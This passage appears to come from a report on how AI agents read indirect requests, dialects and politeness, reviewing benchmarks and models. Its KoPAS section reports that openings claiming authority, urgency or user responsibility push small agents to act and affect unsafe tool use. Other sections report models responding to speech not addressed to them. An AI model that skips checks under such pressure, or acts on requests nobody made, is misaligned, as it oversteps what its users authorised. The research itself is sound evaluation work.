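The first term is informativeness. It is the natural logarithm, ln, of the probability that the literal listener would give to the true state, so it is highest when the words would lead that listener straight to the truth. K(w) is how kind the phrase sounds, which the researchers took from the politeness ratings in their third experiment. C(w) is the cost of saying it, which is higher when the speaker adds a word. The numbers a and b set how much the speaker cares about being informative and about being kind. The speaker usually picks the phrase with the highest value, but not always:

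S1(w | s) ∝ exp U(w | s)

S1(w | s) is the probability that a speaker who knows the state is s will say w. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of U, so a phrase with a slightly higher U is slightly more likely.

The third step is the pragmatic listener, who stands for the real participants and reasons backwards from the phrase to the state:

L1(s | w) ∝ S1(w | s) × P(s)

L1(s | w) is this listener's final estimate of how likely each state is. Machino and colleagues explain that the more effort an extra word takes, the more the listener assumes that the speaker had a reason to add it. People in two countries could therefore give "very" the same literal meaning and still interpret it differently, if those in one country saw extra words as more effort.

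### One fault report, two readings

Suppose an agent watches a company's systems at night. It estimates the seriousness of each fault from 1 to 4, and it has been told to phone the engineer on duty if the estimate is above 2.5 and otherwise to leave a note for the morning. A technician writes, "The fault is quite serious."

Before the message, all four levels are equally likely. The technician could have written "serious", "quite serious" or "very serious". "Serious" fits all four levels, and "very serious" fits levels 3 and 4. "Quite serious" fits levels 1 to 3 in the British reading and levels 2 to 4 in the American reading. To simplify the arithmetic, the example treats all three phrases as equally kind, so kindness doesn't affect the choice. The weight on informativeness, a, is 1, and the penalty for an extra word is ln 2, which halves a phrase's chances.

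Take a fault at level 3. A literal listener who hears "serious" gives level 3 a probability of 1/4. "Quite serious" fits three levels, so it scores 1/3, which the cost of the extra word halves to 1/6. "Very serious" fits two levels, so it scores 1/2, halved to 1/4. The three scores add up to 2/3, and "quite serious" has a quarter of that total, so a technician facing a level 3 fault writes it 25% of the time. At level 2, "very serious" no longer fits, and the share of "quite serious" rises to 40%. The other levels work the same way:

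| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British: literal listener | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| British: chance the speaker writes "quite serious" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| British: pragmatic listener | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0 |
| American: literal listener | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| American: chance the speaker writes "quite serious" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| American: pragmatic listener | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

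The British reading gives an average of about 1.9, so the agent leaves a note, while the American reading gives about 2.8, so the agent phones the engineer. Reasoning about the speaker lowers both estimates slightly, from 2 and 3, because a technician with a worse fault might have written "very serious".

If the technician is British and the agent uses the American thresholds, the agent assigns level 1 a probability of zero, even though a British writer uses the phrase as freely at level 1 as at level 2. Reasoning further about the technician's choice of words doesn't help, because that reasoning also relies on the wrong thresholds. The probabilities still add up to 1, and nothing in the calculation marks the result as doubtful.

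An agent that did not know which country the technician came from, and considered both equally likely, would estimate an average fault level of about 2.3. It would leave a note based on that average, but it would also find a 38% chance that the fault was at level 3 or 4, which is a good reason to ask the technician before deciding. If it had assumed either country alone, it would not have known how unsure to be about what the phrase means.

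### Which differences the data support

The real model has fifteen adjustable numbers, or parameters. Twelve are thresholds, two for each of the five words and two for an adjective on its own. The other three are the penalty for an extra word and the weights on informativeness and kindness. Machino and colleagues fitted nine versions of the model to data from the first experiment. One version used the same parameters for British and American readers, and the other eight let some or all parameters differ by country.

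A version with more parameters will nearly always fit better, even if the extra ones capture only noise. The researchers therefore used two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the version fits. Lower scores are better. AIC adds 2 points per parameter, while BIC adds an amount that grows with the amount of data, about 8 points per parameter here.

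| What may differ between the countries | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Cost and weight on informativeness | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| All literal meanings | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

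The version in which everything differs scores best by AIC, and the one in which only the meaning of "quite" differs scores best by BIC. By BIC, the version with every difference does worse than the version with none. The researchers concluded that literal meanings and habits of reasoning about speakers both differ between the countries, but the scores support the difference in meanings better than the difference in reasoning. Letting cost and informativeness differ improves both scores over no difference, but by less than letting "quite" differ. None of the nine versions let cost and informativeness differ while "quite" was the only word whose meaning differed, which would have been the fairest test of whether both kinds of difference are needed.

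The scores also don't clearly show that "quite" is the word that matters, since a difference in "very" explains them almost as well. The narrator experiment is better evidence that "quite" matters, because it was the only word that still differed there.

Letting the weight on kindness vary between countries did not improve the model's fit, and removing kindness altogether barely worsened it. This is odd, since the politeness ratings did help to predict people's answers in the ordinary statistical analysis. The researchers suspect that the ratings also reflected things like sarcasm and exaggeration, which the model does not include.

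Participants in these experiments judged how helpful someone had found some tips, or how boring something was. They did not give or follow instructions, so applying the results to instructions is an inference. That inference is fairly safe when an instruction depends on a description, as in "Refund any customer who is quite unhappy." It is much less safe for how strongly a request is meant. The experiments do not show how either group would read "It would be quite helpful if you removed the pricing page." The shifts were also small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and would change what a reader does only in borderline cases.

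### When the listener has the wrong idea of the speaker

The agent in the fault report went wrong because it made a false assumption about the person writing. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) analysed this kind of mistake in robots that learn what people want by watching them, and asked which false assumption does more damage.

Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that watches a person walk to a destination. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, and has to work out whether the grass is allowed too. A literal person, in their terms, simply walks to the destination and takes either route equally often if the grass is allowed. A pedagogic person is trying to teach the robot, and always walks on the grass if it is allowed, to show that it is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

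Suppose both robots start with even odds that the grass is allowed, and then the person takes the pavement. The literal robot assumes the person would always take the pavement if the grass were forbidden, and would take it half the time if the grass were allowed, so it lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to one in three. The pedagogic robot assumes a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed, so it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. It may be wrong if the person was not teaching and just happened to take the pavement.

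Milli and Dragan proved that the pattern holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal. Write U(H, R) for how well the two do together, with H0 and H1 for the literal and pedagogic person and R0 and R1 for the literal and pedagogic robot. Then:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof has one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as the literal person would. The literal robot is the best partner for the literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help either. In two of the four pairs, the robot is wrong about the person, and the worse of these is the pair in which the robot assumes a literal person is teaching.

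They also tested the robots on records of sixty people moving through a simple grid on a screen. Each of three tile colours could either be safe or lose the player points, which made eight possible sets of rules, and the robot had to work out the true set from each person's path. Some people played only for their own points. The researchers told others that a learner would watch and that they would earn the learner's points as well. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with the people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, even with the people who were teaching, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

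The pedagogic robot did better when simulated teachers behaved exactly as the theory says teachers should, so its worse results with real people came from how those people teach. The model of a teacher was the better description for only 70% of the people who had been told that a learner would watch. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real participants must have differed from the model in other ways too.

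A better model of how people phrase instructions will not necessarily make an agent better at working out what they want. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model of people that allowed for a mixture of teaching and not teaching. It predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's guesses about the rules did not improve. Milli and Dragan also used a small example to show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring people's aims. In the example, people with either of two aims may send the same ambiguous signal. The more accurate model correctly represents how often people with each aim send it, but assumes that the two aims are equally common, when one is twice as common as the other. It therefore treats both aims as equally likely when it receives the signal. A second model makes the same assumption but also overstates how often people with the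 more common aim send the signal. These two errors happen to cancel out, so it guesses the aim better.

Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot reasons like the pragmatic listener, drawing conclusions from what the person could have done and didn't. Their robots watched movements instead of reading sentences, however, and the people differed in whether they were teaching, not in where they had learned English. A British reader who wrongly takes an American's missing "please" as a sign of annoyance is also drawing a conclusion from what someone didn't do. Such conclusions are useful between people who share the same habits, but they can be worse than no conclusion when the habits differ.

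This does not mean that an agent should take every sentence at face value. Milli and Dragan's literal robot assumes that people act sensibly towards their goals, which is different from answering "Yes" to "Can you shut the door?" A more cautious reader would still need to know which dialect's meanings to apply. In the fault report, the British and American listeners interpret the words differently before either has thought about the technician.

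## Do language models recognise indirect requests?

An agent can know what every word in a message means and still not know whether it is being asked to act. Suppose a sales manager tells an email agent, "The client hasn't seen the new prices." If the manager wants the agent to send the prices and the agent only takes note, it has missed a request. If the manager then asks, "Have we paid the printer?" just to find out, and the agent pays the printer, it has mistaken a question for a request.

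A good test has to check for both missed requests and imagined ones. If every item contains an indirect request, a model that treats all remarks as requests will get full marks. Most of the tests below consist mainly of real requests, so they measure missed requests much better than imagined ones.

People may hint more in their prompts than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more often indirect, implicit or fragmentary, and had fewer politeness markers. However, people who share their conversations may not be typical, and a fragment like "shorter, less formal" is easier to act on than a hint.

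### The same sentence in two settings

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts identical sentences into different situations. In one, Younghee is getting ready to go out and asks her husband about the weather, and he answers, "It's nice outside," to give her information. In the other, her husband has been lying on the sofa all weekend, and Younghee says the same words to him to suggest going out.

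The test has 240 items in Korean, or 120 such pairs. In a third of the pairs the hidden meaning is a suggestion or request, and in the rest it is a promise or a feeling such as praise. Each item offers four answers: the right one, the one that would be right in the paired situation, and two chosen at random. Twelve models took the test three times each, and 52 South Koreans aged 20 to 30 took it for comparison. These are some of the scores:

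| | Sentence meant literally | Sentence with a hidden meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 84% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 31% |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse on hidden meanings than on literal ones, by an average of 32 percentage points. Seven of them beat the human participants on the literal sentences, so a general weakness in Korean cannot explain their results. They tended to choose the literal reading, which helped whenever it was correct. Most models' wrong answers also came mainly from choosing the literal reading in place of the hidden one, or the reverse, even though this was only one of three wrong options.

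The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which found more of the hidden meanings than any other model but did worse on the literal sentences than the seven models that outscored people on them. Its overall score of 72% is close to Mistral Medium's 67%, which hides how differently the two models behave.

Whether Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Medium would make the better assistant depends partly on how often people hint. If ten of 100 remarks like those in the test hid a request, then at the models' overall test scores, Claude 3 Opus would catch seven or eight of the ten and misread up to 28 of the other 90. Mistral Medium would catch four or five and misread up to 11. Koo and colleagues chose sentences that could be read as requests or not, so everyday remarks should cause fewer mistakes. But an agent that is good at spotting hints could still do a lot of things nobody asked for.

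Requests were the hardest of the three kinds of hidden meaning. People recognised 72% of them, Claude 3 Opus 63%, Mistral Large 38% and Claude 3 Sonnet 23%. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold," 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models took it as a request. When a restaurant worker told a queue of customers, "It's sold out," every person and every model took it as information. Koo and colleagues counted that as wrong because they had meant the remark as a suggestion to eat elsewhere. Since none of the Korean participants took it that way, the answer key may be wrong on this item.

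The study appeared in 2025, but its models date from spring 2024 or earlier. A newer benchmark, *PILAPS* (2026), suggests that models still lean towards literal readings. It covers English and Chinese, and in both languages literal readings made up more than 84% of the errors on indirect speech. This figure doesn't show how often models made errors. The test format may also contribute to the literal errors, because a literal answer option tends to repeat words from the sentence, which may make a model more likely to choose it.

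### How much a hint can leave out

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, August 2026) presents a test in which part of the context is in a picture. Each of its 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English, shows people in a setting such as an office, a home or a shop. The model reads what one of them says and picks the speaker's purpose from four options. Kim and colleagues graded the remarks on the directness scale from the 1989 cross-cultural project, leaving out direct orders.

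They tested eight models. The table gives the average accuracy for all eight and for the two multilingual commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3:

| Kind of request | Example | English: all eight | English: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | Korean: all eight | Korean: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Can you open the window? | 80% | 93% | 77% | 100% |
| Strong hint | I wish we had some fresh air. | 85% | 100% | 58% | 86% |
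| Mild hint | The air feels stuffy. | 45% | 70% | 50% | 75% |

In English, the models were no less accurate on strong hints than on conventional requests. Their accuracy fell sharply only when the remark contained nothing about the action the speaker wanted. In Korean, accuracy was already lower for strong hints. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. Gemini 3 got 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones right, while the five small open models ranged from 29% to 76% in English and from 25% to 52% in Korean.

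Training on Korean didn't clearly help with the harder Korean items, although Kim and colleagues concluded that commercial models built for Korean gain an advantage as hints get fainter. HyperCLOVA, the only such model they tested, scored 81% on strong hints and 76% on mild ones, compared with 86% and 75% for the two multilingual models. With so few items, that is no real difference. Even the gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in English is only about five items.

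The pictures also mattered less than Kim and colleagues intended. They wrote many of the remarks so that nobody could identify the request from the words alone, and checked this by giving each model pictures from the wrong items. Gemini 3's accuracy in English fell from 93% to 80%, and GPT-5.2's from 82% to 73%. The models were using the pictures, but they could still answer most questions without the right picture, perhaps because the answer options made the correct one too easy to guess.

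Every remark in this test is a request of some kind, so the test measures whether a model misses a request or mistakes it for a different one, but not whether it sees a request where there is none. The model is also asked what function the remark serves in the conversation, which prompts it to look beyond the literal meaning, whereas a working agent gets only the remark.

### Acting on a hint

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to indirect requests when they aren't asked to interpret them. They took requests from three existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each as a hint, a need, an observation or an expression of uncertainty. A second model checked that each new version still asked for the same thing. Two of the researchers also checked a sample by hand and agreed in every case on whether the rewrite had kept the original intent.

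One benchmark asks questions about a person's emails. The other two give an agent tools and a job to do. The main model was GPT-5.6-terra, the newest in any of these studies:

| Benchmark | Task | Success with the original wording | Change when the request became a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA | Answer a question from an email archive | 92.8% | −3.2 points |
| ToolTalk | Use tools during a conversation | 52.7% | −22.4 points |
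| WorkBench | Complete office tasks by email | 90.7% | −10.7 points |

Rewriting the same requests in plain, direct language changed the scores by less than three points, so rewording alone was not the main cause of the drop. Two other models also scored lower on ToolTalk when requests were phrased as hints, by 20 and 14 points. The benchmarks measure success in different ways, so the results don't prove that hints affect how well models carry out actions more than how well they answer questions.

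The agents' errors were mostly omissions. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that GPT-5.6-terra made fell by 11 percentage points, while its rate of incorrect actions didn't rise significantly. On WorkBench, it used at least one tool in 98.5% of the hinted tasks. It usually noticed that there was something to do and started, but then did only part of the job or got it wrong. The user would receive a fluent reply and might not check what was missing.

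Some of these failures may reflect caution. The benchmarks grade the agent's actions, so an agent that answered a hint with "Would you like me to send it?" would lose marks as if it had missed the request. Many users would prefer that question to a wrong guess. Chen, Dutt and colleagues also found acceptable hints for only 64 of the 90 WorkBench tasks, so their result leaves out many tasks for which a hint was hard to write.

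The study's count of incorrect actions is useful, but it doesn't measure how often agents mistake a simple question for a request, because every prompt contained a request.

### Hearing a request that isn't there

Voice assistants constantly have to judge whether a remark is a request to them, because they also hear speech that isn't addressed to them. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni Demand Understanding*, tested 14 models on 2,078 scenes, some with sound only and some with video. In some scenes, a user wants something from the assistant. In others, somebody says something that sounds like a request but the assistant should not intervene, for example because the line comes from a television or one person is asking another for help.

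Eleven of the 14 models responded to more than half of the scenes in which they should have done nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score on the video scenes, responded wrongly to 41% of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 28% of the video scenes and 16% of the sound-only ones.

A model could be good at working out what users wanted and still respond when nobody had asked it to. On the sound-only scenes, Seed 2.0 Lite recovered 78% of the important details of real requests, the most of any model, but it also responded to 81% of the scenes that contained no request for it. Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered 66% of the details. Claude 3 Opus showed a milder version of the same trade-off in Korean.

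The models also did worse than usual on real requests that users only described or hinted at, by 7 points with video and 8 with sound alone. The same systems therefore reacted to the form of a request when it wasn't meant for them and had trouble with real requests that lacked the usual form.

These error rates are probably higher than a household would see. Chen, Chu and colleagues removed scripts whose wording alone showed that the assistant should stay silent, so only difficult cases remained. Most of the errors they measured were about who was being addressed. For example, "Turn that down" is an order, but it isn't meant for the assistant if the speaker is talking to a teenager. An agent that edits a file when a developer has only asked about it makes a different mistake, because the developer is talking to the agent but wants an answer.

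### When a polite "no" isn't a refusal

In Iran, a taxi driver may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying. This is an example of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to decline, and decline offers they are happy to accept. Even when someone plainly says "yes" or "no", the listener has to work out whether they mean it.

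*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 short role-plays to test whether models follow the customs of taarof. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss offers coffee, and it should decline at first. About 30% of the role-plays call for a straightforward response. For example, declining would be rude when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive. The test can therefore detect a model that performs taarof everywhere as well as one that never does.

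GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50. In English, the five models gave suitable replies to between 34% and 42% of the role-plays that called for taarof, and to between 76% and 93% of the others. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 of the role-plays to three groups of 11 people:

| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
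|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom. Even native speakers gave a different answer than expected nearly a fifth of the time, so the expected answers describe a tendency rather than a fixed rule.

Translating the prompts into Persian raised scores substantially on role-plays that called for taarof. DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25. Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of it trained further on Persian text, gained 13 and 11. The English prompts already said that the scene was in Iran, so some models evidently had knowledge of taarof that they didn't use in English. This matters for Iranians who write to an agent in English, because they may still follow the custom when the model doesn't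 take it into account.

Further training also helped. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 105 role-plays kept out of its training. Where taarof was expected, the model's accuracy before this training was 37%, or 58% when the prompt included 12 worked examples. Training on suitable replies raised it to 59%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 79%, close to the native speakers' score. Accuracy on the other role-plays also rose slightly, so the model had not just learned to decline everything.

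A general politeness test would have missed most of the problem. Polite Guard, a classifier from Intel, rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations. In one role-play, a co-worker offers to share lunch, and the model answers, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The reply is polite in English, but an Iranian would expect at least one refusal first.

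Some suitable replies also came with bad reasons. GPT-4o declined a female co-worker's food, saying that men and women in Iran should not share it, although the custom in that situation has nothing to do with gender. The scoring counts a refusal like this as correct.

The study tested how the five models, all from 2024, behave when they play an Iranian. An agent more often needs to interpret what an Iranian user says. If it offers to rearrange a meeting and the user replies, "No, please don't trouble yourself," the user may want it to offer again or may want the meeting left alone. A model that knows when to decline coffee may still be unable to tell which the user means. Learning to discount polite refusals would also be dangerous, since some of them are sincere, and the agent can easily offer a second time instead.

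### Who is speaking to whom

The right reading of a remark often depends on the relative rank of the speaker and listener. "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend" may be a cheerful offer between colleagues, but a junior employee who says it to a manager may feel unable to refuse.

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark of 300 scenes in which someone is sarcastic, evasive, passive-aggressive, politely critical or hard to read. Each scene is labelled with the power relation between the speakers. The model receives the situation, the two people's roles and the remark, and chooses the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. *CEI* tests whether models recognise emotions rather than requests, but if an employee says "sure" to working at the weekend, a model that cannot tell they are unhappy about it is likely to take the answer at face value.

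The best of seven models, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the expected emotion 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't raise their average score. Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with a human figure of 54%, but that is the share of scenes on which exactly two of the three human annotators agreed. Individual annotators matched the final answer 61% of the time. That is a closer comparison, but it favours the annotators because their own votes helped decide the answer.

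People found the task hard too. In 31% of the scenes, the three annotators each chose a different emotion, and another reviewer had to pick one. Formatting also contributed to some of the models' low scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13%, but the scoring program could not read the format of 37% of its replies and counted them as wrong.

Chun and colleagues did not report the models' scores separately for each power relation, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how power affects the models' readings. Those scores would give only a rough answer. The speakers are equals in 217 scenes, the speaker has more power in 61, and the speaker has less power in only 22, where one scene would move a model's score by about 4.5 percentage points.

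## Does polite or deferential wording change what a model does?

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers about 250,000 conversations. Users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving terse commands with no softening, polite in 5.6%, and deferential, meaning very apologetic or full of hedges, in 0.4%. Those who write politely may not be a random sample of users, because habits such as the routine British "please" and the polite verb endings of Korean differ between groups. If politeness changes what a model does, some groups will get different results from the same request.

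Polite wording can hide a request, as when a model mistakes a hint for a remark. Most experiments on politeness don't test this, because they add a polite or rude phrase to the start of an already complete request. The user's aim should therefore be equally clear in every version.

### An early comparison of English, Chinese and Japanese

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in each of three languages, and had native speakers rank them to check the order. Level 8 was the most polite and level 1 was extremely rude. The prompts introduced multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered in all three languages, and one further model answered in each. These are some of the scores:

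| Model and language | Most polite (level 8) | Best score | Rudest (level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 60.0 | 60.0 (level 8) | 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5, Chinese | 20.9 | 23.4 (level 5) | 19.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Japanese | 50.0 | 52.0 (level 2) | 44.8 |
| GPT-4, English | 75.8 | 79.1 (level 4) | 76.5 |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 29.7 | 30.6 (level 4) | 29.9 |
| GPT-4, Japanese | 72.0 | 73.6 (level 4) | 71.2 |
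| Llama 2 70B, English | 55.1 | 55.3 (level 7) | 28.4 |

The Chinese scores look low because only part of that exam counted towards the total. Yin and colleagues concluded that the best level of politeness differs by language, and suggested that models reflect each language's culture. GPT-3.5 fits that description, since its best level was at the top of the scale in English but near the bottom in Japanese. GPT-4 fits it less well, because it did best at level 4 in all three languages and its scores varied little in Chinese and Japanese. Cultural norms of politeness also make it hard to explain why its English scores jumped from 73.9 at level 3 to 79.1 at level 4.

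Llama 2 had by far the largest drop. It scored 28.4 with the rudest prompt, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained as an assistant, scored 51.2 on the same prompt, so the rudeness had not made the questions harder to understand. The assistant may have refused to answer, as it often did with the rudest prompts in another part of the study, and the scoring program would count a refusal as wrong.

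A year later, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported the opposite effect. GPT-4o answered 80.8% of questions correctly with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. The test used only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 1,446 questions in six subjects and three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout). The polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Scores for any two tones differed by no more than about three percentage points in any subject. Four of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. In most of the small differences, the rude version scored lower. For exam questions, the early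 effect has largely disappeared, either because the models have changed or because it was never very large outside a few cases.

### Five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish

Exam questions give a model little room to respond differently. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) asked models for explanations instead. Their PLUM collection contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five tones. For a question about quantum entanglement, a friendly prompt begins "Could you please help me understand", a deferential one apologises for the bother, and a direct one orders an explanation. Of the two rude prompts, one challenges the model ("Seriously? You don't already know") and the other is condescending.

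Mehta and colleagues gave five models each prompt with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, collecting 22,500 responses in total. They reported that polite prompts could raise quality by up to 11%, but that the best tone varied with the language and the model. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly prompts and Llama 3 with challenging ones, while GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek did best with direct orders. In Spanish, all five models scored highest on the challenging prompts and lowest on the friendly ones.

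The statistical tests support much less than the descriptions suggest. In English, the tone of the prompt had no significant effect across the five models (p = 0.211), but the tone of the earlier conversation did (p = 0.019). In Hindi, neither had a significant effect. Spanish was the only language in which the tone of the prompt had a reliable effect (p = 0.001), accounting for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The advice to be deferential in Hindi therefore rests on differences that could easily be noise.

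It is also unclear what the Spanish result means for a user. Each quality score is the average of eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and none of them checks whether the explanation is correct. A challenging prompt might produce shorter sentences and score higher without teaching anyone more. The readability formula was also developed for English, where words have fewer syllables on average than in Spanish, so the lower scores in Spanish and Hindi don't show that the models explained things worse.

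Tone may affect how much help a person gets even if it doesn't affect correctness. As prompts became less polite in the earlier three-language study, English summaries generally became shorter while their quality scores held steady. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, simulated 18,000 conversations in which one model played a cook and another an assistant. They based four of the cook's five styles on how real people had written to a cooking assistant, and added a rude fifth.

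Cooks who showed interest and asked questions got replies that were 63% to 89% longer and contained 21% to 38% more facts than the replies to cooks who wrote things like "next". Some of this gap probably comes from the questions rather than the tone, since they gave the assistant more to answer. In the more informative comparison, between polite and rude cooks, the rude cooks got longer replies, but the number of facts differed by less than 10%.

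### One Korean task, asked six ways

Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, tested whether the form of a request changes what agents do. The test, KoPAS, has 52 families of tasks in Korean. Each family pairs a harmful request with a harmless one on a related topic, such as writing a security procedure to prevent data leaks. Kim wrote each request in six forms by adding a fixed opening to the same sentence, and gave the agent the same simulated tools every time.

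The agents ran on three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They attempted each harmless task three times in each form, for 156 attempts per form. An attempt succeeded if the agent made the right tool calls or left the simulated system in the right state. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed:

| Form | Sense of the added opening | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
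|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (nothing added) | 11.5% | 10.9% | 55.1% |
| Honorific | Sorry for the trouble, but could you deal with this? | 67.3% | 26.3% | 59.0% |
| Indirect | Someone has asked whether this might be possible. | 36.5% | 25.6% | 52.6% |
| Authority | My superior wants this done now, with no more checks. | 78.8% | 24.4% | 63.5% |
| Urgency | This is late, so act at once and check procedures later. | 64.1% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
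| Responsibility | I'll answer for any problems and do the paperwork. | 94.2% | 39.7% | 42.3% |
| Average | | 58.8% | 26.6% | 50.3% |

Qwen3-8B completed 18 of 156 attempts with neutral wording and 147 when the user took responsibility. The wording also changed how the models ranked. With neutral wording, Qwen3-32B completed nearly five times as many tasks as either of the other two models, so anyone who tested only neutral requests would choose it. But Qwen3-8B was ahead with four of the other five wordings and on average, and Qwen3-32B came last when the request was urgent.

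The honorific form is the cleanest test of politeness because its opening adds no orders about procedure. It raised completion for all three models, but the gain ranged from 56 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to only 4 points, or six attempts, for Qwen3-32B. The neutral form already used an ordinary polite request ending, so the comparison is between polite and more polite wording. Every version kept that full request, so even the "indirect" form stated the request explicitly, unlike the hints that models often miss.

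Qwen3-8B could clearly do most of the tasks, but it may have done poorly with neutral wording because it wrote its answer as text without using the tools, which would usually fail a check of tool calls. Several of the openings mention dealing with something or taking action, and such words may be enough to make a model use its tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that, across 300 tasks, a tool call was Qwen3-8B's most likely first step in 100% of cases when the request used a verb of execution, 86.7% with a neutral verb and 0% with a verb of analysis. That experiment did not use Kim's openings, so it only suggests an explanation. If that explanation is right, the honorific opening may have helped because it contains "deal with this", not because it is courteous.

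Kim's own checks show how hard it is to separate these influences. Three Korean speakers rated a sample of prompts on five-point scales. They found the prompts natural, but rated the authority and urgency forms 4.1 and 4.6 for suggesting that the agent could skip procedures, and the responsibility form 3.9 for suggesting authorisation. Each form had only one opening, so the results may depend on its exact words. All three models belong to one family, are small by current standards and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Unsafe tool use on harmful requests also varied with the form, but none of the differences Kim tested in a control experiment remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

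### "Must", "should" and orders without either

People also soften an order by changing "you must" to "you should" or "you might want to". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, studied how verbs of obligation affect a model's judgment of what someone has to do. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no duty, and asked models whether the results were "deontic", meaning about duties or permissions. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic, and 98% of the altered ones.

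This result is less surprising than it looks, because a linguist might well call "You must bring an umbrella" deontic even if no law requires umbrellas. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked directly about obligations. But when they asked whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the added verb. Giving models four worked examples and prompting them to explain their reasoning also cut the average share of everyday sentences they classified as obligations from 88% to 28%.

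Averaged across models, adding "must" to everyday sentences led models to read 86% of them as obligations, compared with 83% for "ought to", 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to". Park and colleagues relate this order to the strength of the verbs, but linguists usually class "have to" with "must", as stronger than "should". The models may be responding to how often each verb appears in rules and instructions. They also seem to treat "must" and "should" much alike, although technical standards carefully distinguish them.

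For softened orders, the most useful comparison is with people. Park and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to rate obligation from 0 to 5:

| Sentence | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
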